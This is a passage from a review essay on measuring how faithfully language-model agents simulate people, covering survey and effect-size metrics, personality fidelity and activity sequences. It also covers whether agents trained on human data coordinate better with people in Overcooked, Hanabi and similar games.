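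Suppose a third set of agents says yes for 50 of the 60 people who said yes and for 10 of the 40 who said no. These agents match the population and most of the individuals.

| Agents | Accuracy | Correlation | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 60% | undefined, as the agents do not vary | 0.24 |
| Random, 60% yes | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| Partly informed | 80% | 0.58 | 0 |

The divergence does not distinguish between the last two rows. This may not matter to a researcher who wants to forecast a vote, but it would matter to a person who wants an agent to anticipate their choices.

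Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, and gives the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. For the agents that always say yes, it is 0.4. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) used it to compare a specialised system, small enough to run on a laptop, with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On opinion surveys, all three had a distance of about 0.06. On new questions, the Claude models did better, at 0.037 and 0.033, against 0.047 for the specialised system. On another set of questions, the specialised system scored 0.045 and the national figure alone scored 0.056, so here too much of the apparent accuracy was available without any simulation.

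Neither measure takes account of the order of the options. If people "agree" and the agents "strongly agree", the distance is the same as if the agents "strongly disagree". Park and colleagues therefore also used the earth mover's distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. For options in order, it is

EMD(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

where F(k) is the share of answers at or below option k. The average distance was 0.31 steps for simulations based on demographics and 0.16 for those that also used interviews and survey answers.

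Agents can closely match the whole population and still be wrong about groups within it. If 65% of men and 55% of women say yes, agents that put the figures at 80% and 40% get the overall split right, assuming equal numbers of each, but turn a 10-point gap into a 40-point one. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that synthetic samples tended to exaggerate group differences and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

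The same problem arises with combinations of answers. Among Park and colleagues' participants, the average correlation between answers to two different questions was 0.12. It was 0.36 in simulations based on demographics and 0.21 in those based on interviews and survey answers. Both kinds of simulation overstated how closely people's answers are related, which comparing one question at a time would not reveal.

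### The size of experimental effects

Experiments compare groups of people in different conditions, so researchers can check whether agents respond to a change in conditions as people do. They usually express the size of an effect as Cohen's d:

d = (average in the treatment group − average in the control group) / SD within the groups

If a message raises people's average support for a policy by half a point and the standard deviation is one point, the standardised effect size d is 0.5. If the message also raises agents' average support by half a point but their standard deviation is a quarter of a point, d is 2. Agents that vary too little can therefore make an effect look too large, in this case by a factor of four, even when their average shifts by the right amount.

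Park and colleagues found this kind of inflation in all their simulations. The simulated effects in the five experiments were too large by a median factor of 8.2 when the simulations used only demographics and 4.9 when they used interviews and survey answers. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size (d), so a researcher who planned a study from an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required. In one experiment, the human effect was tiny and not statistically significant (d = 0.04), but the demographic simulations produced a significant effect (d = 0.23).

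*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents HumanStudy-Bench, a benchmark built around comparisons of this kind. The researchers reconstructed 12 published studies and scored 45 hypotheses that later research on people had supported. One is that people prefer a sure option when a choice is about gains but a risky one when the same choice is about losses. The researchers tested 10 models, with 6,588 simulated participants in each set-up, and used two scores to measure agreement.

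The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether the human and the simulated results support the same conclusion. For each statistical test, the researchers estimate the probability that the effect is positive, negative or absent, once from the human results (h) and once from the agents' results (a). They then calculate the probability that the two agree:

PAS = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

If the human and agent results both make a positive effect 90% likely and no effect 10% likely, the score is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the agents' results instead make a negative effect 90% likely, the score is 0.01. The score also depends on how clear the human results are. If they make a positive effect and no effect equally likely, agents whose results show a positive effect with certainty score only 0.5.

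The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) measures whether the effects have the right size:

ECS = 1 − MSE / V

MSE is the average squared difference between the human and simulated effects, and V is what that average would be if the two sets were uncorrelated. Suppose the human effects in three tests are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the agents' effects are double those, at 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. The correlation is 1, but MSE is 0.31 and V is 0.55, so the ECS is only 0.44. Park and colleagues' simulations show why it is useful to measure more than correlation, since their effects correlated at 0.92 with the human ones but were several times too large.

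On HumanStudy-Bench, agents tended to get a finding clearly right or clearly wrong. A quarter of the individual PAS scores were above 0.9 and 31% were below 0.1. Where people showed an effect in a particular direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. GPT-5 Nano had the highest ECS, 0.29, when instructed to act as a human participant, but that instruction did not reliably improve agreement across the ten models. Adding demographic details raised the PAS by 0.034 on average, and adding a life story made almost no further difference, because it helped with some hypotheses and hurt with others.

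These scores deserve some caution because many of the models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The published effects may also be too large. For example, the original study found that people offer more money when the other player can refuse, with an effect of 1.58, but two of the follow-ups cited in support found about 0.4. An agent that matched the later research would lose points. However, inflated published effects cannot be the main reason for the low scores, because simulated effects were more often too large than too small even compared with the published ones.

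The opposite worry is that a model may reproduce a famous experiment's result because that result was in its training data. For example, Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins strongly tended to stick with a default option in a classic version of an experiment but not in a newly designed one.

### Differences between people

To check whether agents also reproduce the ways in which people differ, *Imperfectly Imperfect*, from November 2026, sets out five fidelity targets:

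1. Marginal fidelity asks whether scores on each test are distributed as they are among people.
2. Calibration fidelity asks whether an agent shows the level of a trait that its instructions specify.
3. Association fidelity asks whether traits and abilities correlate with one another as they do in people.
4. Transfer fidelity asks whether those traits predict decisions as they do in people.
5. Error-type fidelity asks whether agents give the wrong answers that people give.

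The researchers compared 473 British and American adults with seven simulated populations, four of them run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one each on Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each agent's instructions specified its personality, how much it enjoyed hard thinking and how reflective it was. People and agents then filled in questionnaires, took two reasoning tests and wrote about what they would do in two situations. The reasoning tests included questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, many people answer 27 cubic feet when asked how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, long and wide, but the hole contains none.

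The agents followed their instructions closely on the questionnaires, where the specified levels accounted for 74% to 96% of the variation in their answers about personality and enjoyment of thinking. On the reasoning tests, however, all the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every question right, even the agents instructed to be unreflective. An agent may therefore describe itself as a person who dislikes thinking hard and then reason flawlessly, so its self-description is poor evidence of how it will behave.

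Results from agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 show why the five targets need separate checks. On one test, the agents gave the tempting wrong answer 33.3% of the time, the same rate as people after adjusting for prior exposure to the questions. But half of the agents made no mistakes, so all the errors came from the other half. Scores on the two reasoning tests correlated at 0.36 in people and at 0.88 or more in all three agent populations whose scores varied. People who fall for one trick question often see through another, but the agents tended to fall for nearly all of them or none.

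In the written decisions, every simulated population showed at least 8 of 15 behaviours more often than people did, by 20 percentage points or more. For instance, when faced with conflicting advice about a medicine, agents were far more likely than people to consult regulators and official guidance. Someone who used them to rehearse how patients might react would be preparing for patients who are more diligent than real ones.

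### Changes of mind

A partner in a long collaboration needs to understand what someone thinks now and anticipate how they will respond to new information. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested both. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about health care, surveillance cameras and zoning, which governs what may be built where. A model had to infer from the interview whether a consideration, such as more accurate technology, made the person more or less favourable to a policy. It then had to predict how the person's views would change under new conditions, for example if cameras kept their footage for only two days. The researchers counted a prediction on a ten-point scale as correct if it came within two points.

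| Basis of the prediction | Current views | Views after new information |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the new views best of the models, but closed well under half of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency on retest. GPT-5-mini did no better than guessing the most common answer. The retest figures are rather rough because they come from only 13 people.

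Li and colleagues also scored the direction of change, counting a prediction as correct if it moved the same way as the person's answer or if both stayed the same. Most errors were about whether a person would change their mind at all. On health care, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a view would change only 49% of the time, but it correctly predicted which way a view would move 89% of the time. The models generally predicted no change too often.

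They then varied the information given to GPT-4o. It predicted 63.1% of the new views correctly when given the person's own interview on the same topic, 44.6% when given their interview on a different topic, and 39.3% when given another person's interview on the same topic, which was about the same as with demographics alone. A person's interview thus helped mainly when it covered the topic being predicted. This supports the idea that Peng and colleagues' twins did poorly partly because the new studies were so unlike the earlier questions. A year of conversations about someone's work may be of little help in predicting how they will react to a new kind of project.

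All of this evidence comes from what people said about their opinions on three political subjects. People may rationalise their reasons, and they may revise a political view quite differently from a plan at work.

### Sequences over time

Behaviour over a day has an order that totals leave out. If one person writes all morning and attends meetings all afternoon, an agent that alternates between the two every ten minutes spends its time in exactly the same proportions. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, the September 2026 study of office life mentioned earlier, therefore used several measures. Three of them were

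- transitions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and simulated values of P(next activity | current activity);
- the switch gap, the number of changes of activity in a simulated day minus the number in a real day;
- within-person variation, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of one person's days.

Eleven cameras recorded a shared office for a working week, and the researchers labelled what people were doing as one of six activities, such as using a computer, having a meal or talking. They simulated the five people with the most data, using Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some simulations, the language model chose each activity based on a description of the person, examples of their days or just their name and pronouns. In others, each activity was chosen using "statistical priors" from that person's records, which measured how likely they were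 to do each activity after the current one and at that time of day. A hybrid combined the two methods.

| Method | Divergence in time use | Divergence in transitions | Switch gap (real days have 26.7 switches) | Within-person variation (0.097 in real life) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.31 to 0.36 | 11 to 15 too few | 0.043 to 0.064 |
| Statistical priors | 0.010 | 0.107 | 38 too many | 0.018 |
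| Hybrid | 0.010 | 0.091 | 32 too many | 0.026 |

Statistical priors brought the totals and transitions much closer to those of real days. They also split the day into more than twice as many pieces as real days had, and made the days nearly identical. The method uses only the current activity and the time of day, so it cannot represent a deadline that keeps someone at their desk all Tuesday. It also draws every day from the same averages, which probably explains why the days were so alike.

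The researchers calculated the priors from the same records they used as the standard, which makes the priors' success less impressive. They wanted to compare methods that had the same evidence, not to forecast new days. The figures come from five people in one office, so they are weak evidence about other workplaces. For a partner deciding when to interrupt, the number of switches may well matter more than the totals.

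### Passing as human

The oldest test of human likeness is the "imitation game", now better known as the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge converses with a respondent and decides whether it is human. The usual measure is how often judges decide that it is.

Liu and colleagues raise three objections to this test. The result depends on what the judge expects, especially about how fluently people write. It is only a yes or a no, so it doesn't show what the agent is missing. And every new agent needs a new set of judges. Liu and colleagues add that as language models have improved, passing has increasingly become a matter of imitating style.

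The test has further problems for long collaborations. An agent passes if it could be *some* human being, so a hundred copies of one convincing conversationalist could all pass. Like the agents that always say yes, each would be plausible, but the population would be far too uniform. An agent also doesn't need to predict anyone's behaviour to pass. A charming agent might pass with no idea what its colleague wanted, and one that predicted the colleague's decisions very well might fail immediately because it replied too quickly. Some uses of human-like agents involve no conversation at all, such as the human proxies that stand in for human partners in the card game Hanabi.

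A short conversation also gives mistakes little chance to appear. Suppose an agent does something no person would do in 1% of its replies, independently each time. The chance of at least one such reply in n replies is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% for ten replies, so a judge in a short test would probably see nothing wrong. It is over 99% for 500 replies, which a colleague might read within a few weeks, so the colleague would almost certainly notice. Other failings, such as forgetting last month's agreement or behaving in exactly the same way every day, cannot show up in a single conversation.

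Replacing the judge with a questionnaire does not solve this. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the 85% result concerned recorded answers to questions and tasks. That work did not test whether the agents could pass for their originals in conversation, convince people who knew the originals well, or maintain any resemblance over time. Even the office study observed its five main participants for only about four days each, which is short compared with a partnership of months.

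## Do agents that learn from human behaviour coordinate better with people?

Suppose a delivery robot and a nurse meet head-on in a narrow corridor. They can pass each other if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. If one steps right and the other left, they are still face to face. Stepping right is therefore a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it.

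An agent that learns to steer the robot by self-play meets only copies of itself, so it settles on one side more or less by accident. Suppose it settles on the left. Nothing in its training reveals a problem, because it gets past its copies every time. But if people step right 80% of the time, it gets past them only 20% of the time. An agent trained by behaviour cloning copies people's habits and steps right 80% of the time too. It succeeds when both step right or both step left:

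0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A third agent uses the same records to predict that people will usually step right, so it always steps right. It succeeds 80% of the time.

| Agent | Success with a copy of itself | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, always left | 100% | 20% |
| Clone, right 80% of the time | 68% | 68% |
| Predicts people, always right | 100% | 80% |

An agent that steps right with probability q succeeds with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest when q is 1. Always stepping right is therefore the best response to these people, where a best response is the behaviour that scores highest with a given partner. An agent that does this is a better partner than the clone, though it is less human-like because people vary which way they step.

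The example leaves out that each person may have a consistent habit and that people learn, both of which matter in practice. If four people in five always step right and the fifth always steps left, an agent that remembers whom it has met could get past everyone from the second meeting on. A nurse who has bumped into the robot twice will probably start stepping left, so even the self-play agent may do better after a while, although the nurse has done all the adapting.

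More complicated tasks have more conventions that agents can disagree about. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and each must reach a different destination. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with copies of themselves, but only 77 with agents from separate training runs.

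### Overcooked

Self-play had produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, so it was natural to try it for cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explained why the success might not carry over. In a competitive game, an agent can plan for its opponent's best play, and any mistake the opponent makes helps the agent. In the paper's example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent assumes its partner will play well. It picks a route that should earn 8 points, but the person makes a mistake and the team gets 1.

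To test this, they built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. There were five kitchens. In one, the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in another, neither can serve a soup without the other's help. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets.
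2. They trained a behaviour clone on each set. One clone was available for training agents. The other served as a human proxy, standing in for a person in tests.
3. They trained one agent by self-play, another in a population of three agents that played with each other, and a third as a best response to the first clone. The third agent began with self-play in most kitchens, because otherwise it tended to let the clone do all the work.
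4. They paired the agents with the human proxy, and then with 60 people recruited online, each of whom played with only one kind of agent.

When paired with the human proxy, the self-play and population agents scored far less than when paired with themselves, and struggled to match even a clone. The best-response agent did much better. The results with real people were similar but weaker. The best-response agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of its rivals in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person paired with this agent also scored significantly more than two people. Carroll and colleagues did not pair the clone with real people, but they infer that the best-response agent would have beaten it in those kitchens, because a clone can rarely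 outdo the people it copies.

These figures exclude games in which people were uncooperative, for example by blocking the agent to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The failures often resembled the one in the corridor. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, and waited for the person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the other. The best-response agent used both pots and could either lead or follow.

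A rough model of people was enough to help, but its quality still mattered. The best-response agent did less well in the two kitchens where the clone was a poor model of people. Carroll and colleagues also tried an agent that planned its moves in advance. It did well when given an exact copy of the proxy it would play with, but when it was given the other clone as its model, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. An agent that relies heavily on its predictions can do very badly when those predictions are slightly wrong.

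The main result may also have arisen because a clone plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not the clone resembles people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. They also suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens, because the agent would need more general ways of coordinating. Later research has followed up both ideas.

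### Training with many partners

An agent trained with one clone has experience with only one partner. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which uses many partners and no human data. It trains several agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that they settle on different conventions, and keeps early versions of each to represent less skilled players. It then trains a final agent as a best response to the whole group. In the corridor, this agent would have trained with partners that step left and partners that step right. Related methods reward variety within the group.

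A group of a few dozen agents still cannot cover everything people might do. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, therefore trained a model that can invent new partners. Their method, GAMMA, has one network that compresses a recorded game into a few numbers, z, which describe a player's style, and another that predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Each new value of z gives a new partner, μ_z. The agent π then learns by reinforcement learning to maximise its average score with partners drawn at random:

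J(π) = E[V(π, μ_z)], with z drawn from p(z)

V is the score the pair can expect. The recorded games can come from people or from simulated agents. If there are few human games, the researchers can train the model mostly on simulated games, adjust it on the human ones, and draw z from around the average human style. The agent then practises mainly with partners that play somewhat like people, but it does not copy them.

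Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens, including a new one where players could make onion or tomato soup and ruin a dish by mixing up the ingredients. In the new kitchen, the best earlier method that used only simulated partners scored 64, while GAMMA trained on the same simulated partners scored 88. The version of GAMMA that also used human games did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest earlier method by 60% in one and 43% in the other.

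Earlier studies had found that a varied group of simulated partners could beat Carroll and colleagues' approach. But in Liang and colleagues' harder kitchen, the best response to a human clone outperformed every earlier method that used no human data. Simulated partners can be varied and still all miss something that people do. One of the earlier methods had produced a group of partners that never learned to use tomatoes, and GAMMA could not use that group's games to generate partners that did.

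The researchers also asked participants for ratings, because people can make up for a bad partner by doing the work themselves, and they may prefer a considerate agent to one that scores more. The ratings mostly agreed with the scores. Participants liked agents that adapted to them. One participant began leaving onions on the counter to save time and noticed that the agent then did the same.

### Hanabi and its human proxies

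Conventions matter even more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A perfect score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets 0. Hints are limited, so good players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. Self-play agents do this too, but with conventions that only they know. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

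Testing every new agent with skilled human players would be slow and expensive. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer human proxies instead, much as developers of language-model assistants use simulated users. They started with behaviour clones trained on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi community. The clones predicted moves well but played badly in unfamiliar situations. When they played with copies of themselves, they scored 0 in 11% to 18% of two-player games and at least 66% of three-player games.

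The researchers therefore trained the clones further by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The quantity to minimise was

L = (1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · KL(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the agent learns to score more. The second term is a penalty. It uses the same KL divergence used to compare distributions of survey answers, here applied to the probabilities that the original clone and the new proxy give to each possible move, and it is zero if those probabilities are identical. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the proxy must stick to the clone. Further training without the penalty produced agents that were weak, incompatible with people, or both. When the penalty was included, the share of zero scores fell below 0.4% for all four proxies.

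Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways that the proxies still played like people:

- **Playing with the clones.** The proxies usually coordinated very well with the original clones, which suggests that they had kept the human conventions. When they failed, they failed completely.
- **Predicting moves.** In two-player games the proxies had not seen, their first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, which was 3 to 8 percentage points worse than the clones. The person's move was among their four likeliest choices 95% of the time. With three players, the first choice matched about 44% of the time.
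- **Style of play.** Two-player proxies gave a hint on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% in the human games. They also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.

The third check compares only averages. All the human games came from players who follow one community's conventions, so the proxies represent keen Hanabi players rather than beginners. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test, which they left for future work, is to have people play with the proxies.

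Other agents could then play up to 1,000 games with the proxies. Agents that needed human data could use only a small public set of 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. The last column below shows how much an agent's choices differed from people's moves in two-player games, so lower figures mean a closer match.

| Agent | Human games used | Score, two players | Score, three players | Distance from people's moves |
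|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | none | 21.04 | not tested | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | small set | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| Clone with further training, as for the proxies | small set | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | none | 9.91 | 14.62 | not tested |
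| Clone | small set | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone | full set | 22.59 | 18.80 | 5.00 |

The plain clone made the most human-like choices and was the worst partner. The best response to that kind of clone chose very differently from people and scored 19.41 with two players. Copying people's moves and working well with them are different skills here, although the clone was a poor partner partly because it had so few games to learn from.

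Off-Belief Learning did best among the agents restricted to the small set, and it used no human games. It discourages private codes by training an agent to interpret moves without assuming its partner shares a special convention. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, played only 100 games and had no special training in Hanabi, so its scores are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

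### Varied kitchens and blocked routes

Carroll and colleagues' suggestion to train one agent in many kitchens worked when Kunal Jha and colleagues tried it in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agents trained only by self-play, but in a large number of computer-generated environments, and learned to cooperate with new partners, including people, in environments they had never seen. Training this way makes a habit such as always going clockwise less useful, because the next kitchen may have no ring to go round.

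*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that training in varied environments is not always enough for an agent to coordinate well with new partners. In a simple task where both players had to go to the same one of two places, an agent trained only in varied environments still formed conventions. With a new partner and new locations, it earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

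Their method trains a group of agents by self-play, then trains a new agent with that group, using many kitchens in both stages. The new agent must also predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move. In November 2026, the researchers reported tests with human proxies and with 73 people, who played in two kitchens. The agent outscored every method they compared it with, although most of those had trained in the test kitchens and it had not. People also found it more adaptive and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

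This agent can predict its partners without having to behave like them. From its internal state, researchers could estimate whether a simulated partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and the estimate became more accurate as the game went on. With human partners, the estimate loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, because the partner was likely to add another. With a less skilled partner, it took the onion to a pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

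Kang and colleagues, whose study dates from May 2026, create varied partners within a single kitchen. They pick a situation s̃ that came up during training, such as a cook standing in a particular spot, and subtract points from the partners for entering it:

new reward = usual reward − α if the pair enters s̃

In practice, the penalty grows as the partners get closer to s̃, so they have to find another way to make soup, which differs with each choice of s̃. The method gradually avoids blocking essential steps, such as picking up a plate, because partners who can't cook teach the agent very little. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, and receives the usual reward throughout.

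In the ring-shaped kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 287 with themselves and 41 with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with blocked partners scored 333 with themselves and 316 with agents from other runs. In a harder kitchen, where the best strategy is to pass onions across a counter, the agents trained with blocked partners scored 246 and 168, so some private conventions remained. Kang and colleagues also tested their agent with human proxies and with 40 people. It scored highest in all five kitchens in both tests. With people, it also had the fewest collisions per soup delivered and was rated highest for smooth coordination.

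Each research team ran the competing methods itself, and Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment, so the exact size of these advantages is uncertain. All the tests used short two-player games in which both players could see the entire kitchen. Other studies relax some of these conditions. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) had people play with agents in games where each player could see only part of the kitchen, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) included teams of three in kitchens where nobody could do well alone.

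### People read the agent's intentions too

People respond to what their partner seems to be planning, but a clone trained on recorded games does not. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, people worked out that self-play agents stuck to a particular route and learned to keep out of the way. The best-response agent could not take advantage of this ability to adapt, because the clone it trained with never learned anything during a game.

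*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an agent who need both a fire extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire, where the person is closer to the hydrant. If the agent assumes that the person will go to the hydrant whatever happens, it has to make the long trip to the extinguisher. If it expects the person to watch and respond, it can head for the hydrant itself and leave the extinguisher to the person, which is quicker.

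An agent that does this needs a model of what the person believes about it. Yu and colleagues used Bayes' rule, as models of how people understand other minds do, to estimate which goal a person would infer from the agent's moves. The estimate depends on whether the person expects an agent with a given goal to take the shortest path or to move as a person would, and the researchers considered both possibilities. Their clone, trained on games by 152 people, correctly predicted 79% of other people's moves, while the shortest-path assumption predicted 45%.

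In a second experiment, 300 people watched an agent's moves and guessed which of two goals it had. They were right only 55% to 60% of the time when the agent had not been trained to make its goal clear, even if it moved like a person. They did better when the agent had received extra reward in training for making its goal easy to infer, and best when that reward was based on a model of people as expecting human-like movement. Moving like a person was therefore not enough to make the agent's goal clear, but training it with a model of how people interpret movement helped.

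The researchers trained agents for the main test, a game in which both players had to reach the same type of goal without colliding. Before recruiting people, they tried each agent with three simulated partners and got these scores.

| Simulated partner | Self-play agent | Fictitious Co-Play agent | Agent trained with the clone | Agent that models beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
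| Clone | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Clone that also infers the agent's goal | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Modelling the partner's beliefs helped a lot when the simulated partner had such beliefs, but did worse than ordinary training with the clone when it had none. The outcome with people therefore depended on which simulated partner they resembled. The agent that modelled beliefs did significantly better than all the others when playing with 400 people, so people were apparently trying to work out what it was doing. However, the setting was a small grid with very few goals, and the model assumed that people interpret an agent the same way however long they have known it, which is doubtful for a partnership that lasts months.

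### Does human data still add anything?

Agents that learn from human behaviour probably do coordinate better with people, but the evidence is patchy even after seven years of research. The best evidence in favour comes from Liang and colleagues, who found that even a few dozen human games improved an agent that had already trained with varied partners. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between an agent trained with a human clone and agents trained with varied simulated partners, although the agent that beat them all relied on human data for its model of beliefs. Two 2026 studies, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Kang and colleagues, show that agents can work well with people without any human data. But neither study lists Carroll and colleagues' method, or the version of GAMMA that uses human games, among the methods it compares against, so they cannot show that human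 data has become unnecessary.

In two-player Hanabi, whether learning from human play helped depended on the amount of data. An agent trained as the best response to a clone of human players scored lower than Off-Belief Learning when the clone had learned from 1,858 games, but higher, by 22.59 to 21.04, when the clone had learned from the full set. The second comparison somewhat favours the agent trained with human data, because the test partners were proxies built from the same games.

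The corridor example suggests that human data should matter most when an agent has had little chance to observe its partner. An agent trained with equal numbers of left-steppers and right-steppers knows that both exist, but it cannot tell which is more common in a real hospital, however varied its simulated partners are. At a first meeting it will succeed half the time, compared with 80% for an agent that has seen records of people. If the same two partners keep meeting, the agent can soon learn which way its partner steps by watching. Overcooked players can watch each other many times within a single game, which may be why training with varied partners works so well there. Hanabi gives players less room to learn this way, because one who misreads three hints may already have lost.

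Records of human behaviour can also show how good coordination differs from bad. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in a game where one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Each player wants to cross an intersection first, and loses points for changing speed and many more for a collision. The study compared good encounters with bad ones, whereas a clone would learn from the crashes as well as the successes. In the good encounters, it became clear early who would go first, one player claimed priority while the other gave way, and the player with the better position or speed usually went first.

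They turned these differences into instructions for five language models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite. Without the instructions, four models had a higher estimated risk of collision than people, while GPT-5.4-Mini was safer but gave way too often. Asking the models to work out the other player's intentions first did not significantly help, and telling them to put safety first made them too cautious. Their instructions gave a better balance of safety and speed. These estimates are rough because the models responded to recordings of people, who could not react to them.

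The researchers then trained a smaller, faster model to follow the same principles and had it play with people in real time. Its total score was nearly four times that of a baseline strategy and 43% higher than that of two people playing together. The model did better than the people whose behaviour it learned from, though the test was a simple keyboard game with no real cars.

### Collaborative behaviour in language-model agents

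Language-model agents can talk about their partner's needs and plans. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) measured both this kind of collaborative behaviour and success at a task. Two players had to match the colours of four pairs of boxes using materials they found around them. One player had an axe and the other a pickaxe, so neither could collect everything alone.

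In trials reported in May 2026, each agent worked with another running on the same model. GLM-4.6 pairs finished the task within half an hour 97.9% of the time, compared with 96.3% for MiniMax-M2 pairs and 50% for Qwen3-Coder pairs. Other language models searched the records for five behaviours: considering the partner's perspective, planning around what the partner was doing, reflecting on one's own actions, inferring the partner's thoughts or feelings, and asking for clarification.

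The Qwen3-Coder agents asked for clarification and planned around their partners more than the others. They also forgot which tools they had and were easily thrown off by mistakes. MiniMax-M2 agents showed much less of every behaviour except reflecting on their own actions, and often repeated work their partner had already done. Yet MiniMax-M2 agents took an average of 510 seconds, almost the same as the 504 seconds for GLM-4.6. On this task, then, agents that sounded more collaborative did not reliably perform better.

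The counts are rather uncertain. The automatic judges' agreement with the one human annotator ranged from fair to substantial, and the agents were instructed to be "agentic and humanlike", so some of the behaviour may result from that instruction. The 27 people in the study played only with GLM-4.6 and mostly enjoyed it. MiniMax-M2 came out after those sessions had started, so it is unknown whether people would have tolerated its tendency to redo their work.

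## Can simulated people stand in for real ones when collaborative agents are trained and tested?

A developer who wants to test how an assistant handles vague or impatient users can recruit such users or have a second language model play them. Researchers call this second model a simulated user. It stands in for people in conversation, as a human proxy does in Hanabi, so its whole purpose is to behave like them.

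The obvious reason to use a simulated person is cost. Another is that records of real conversations are fixed. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an essay on how developers test assistants, points out that a log cannot show how the person would have replied if the assistant had asked a question instead of answering. With a simulated user, developers can get replies to both versions.

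### How a simulated user works

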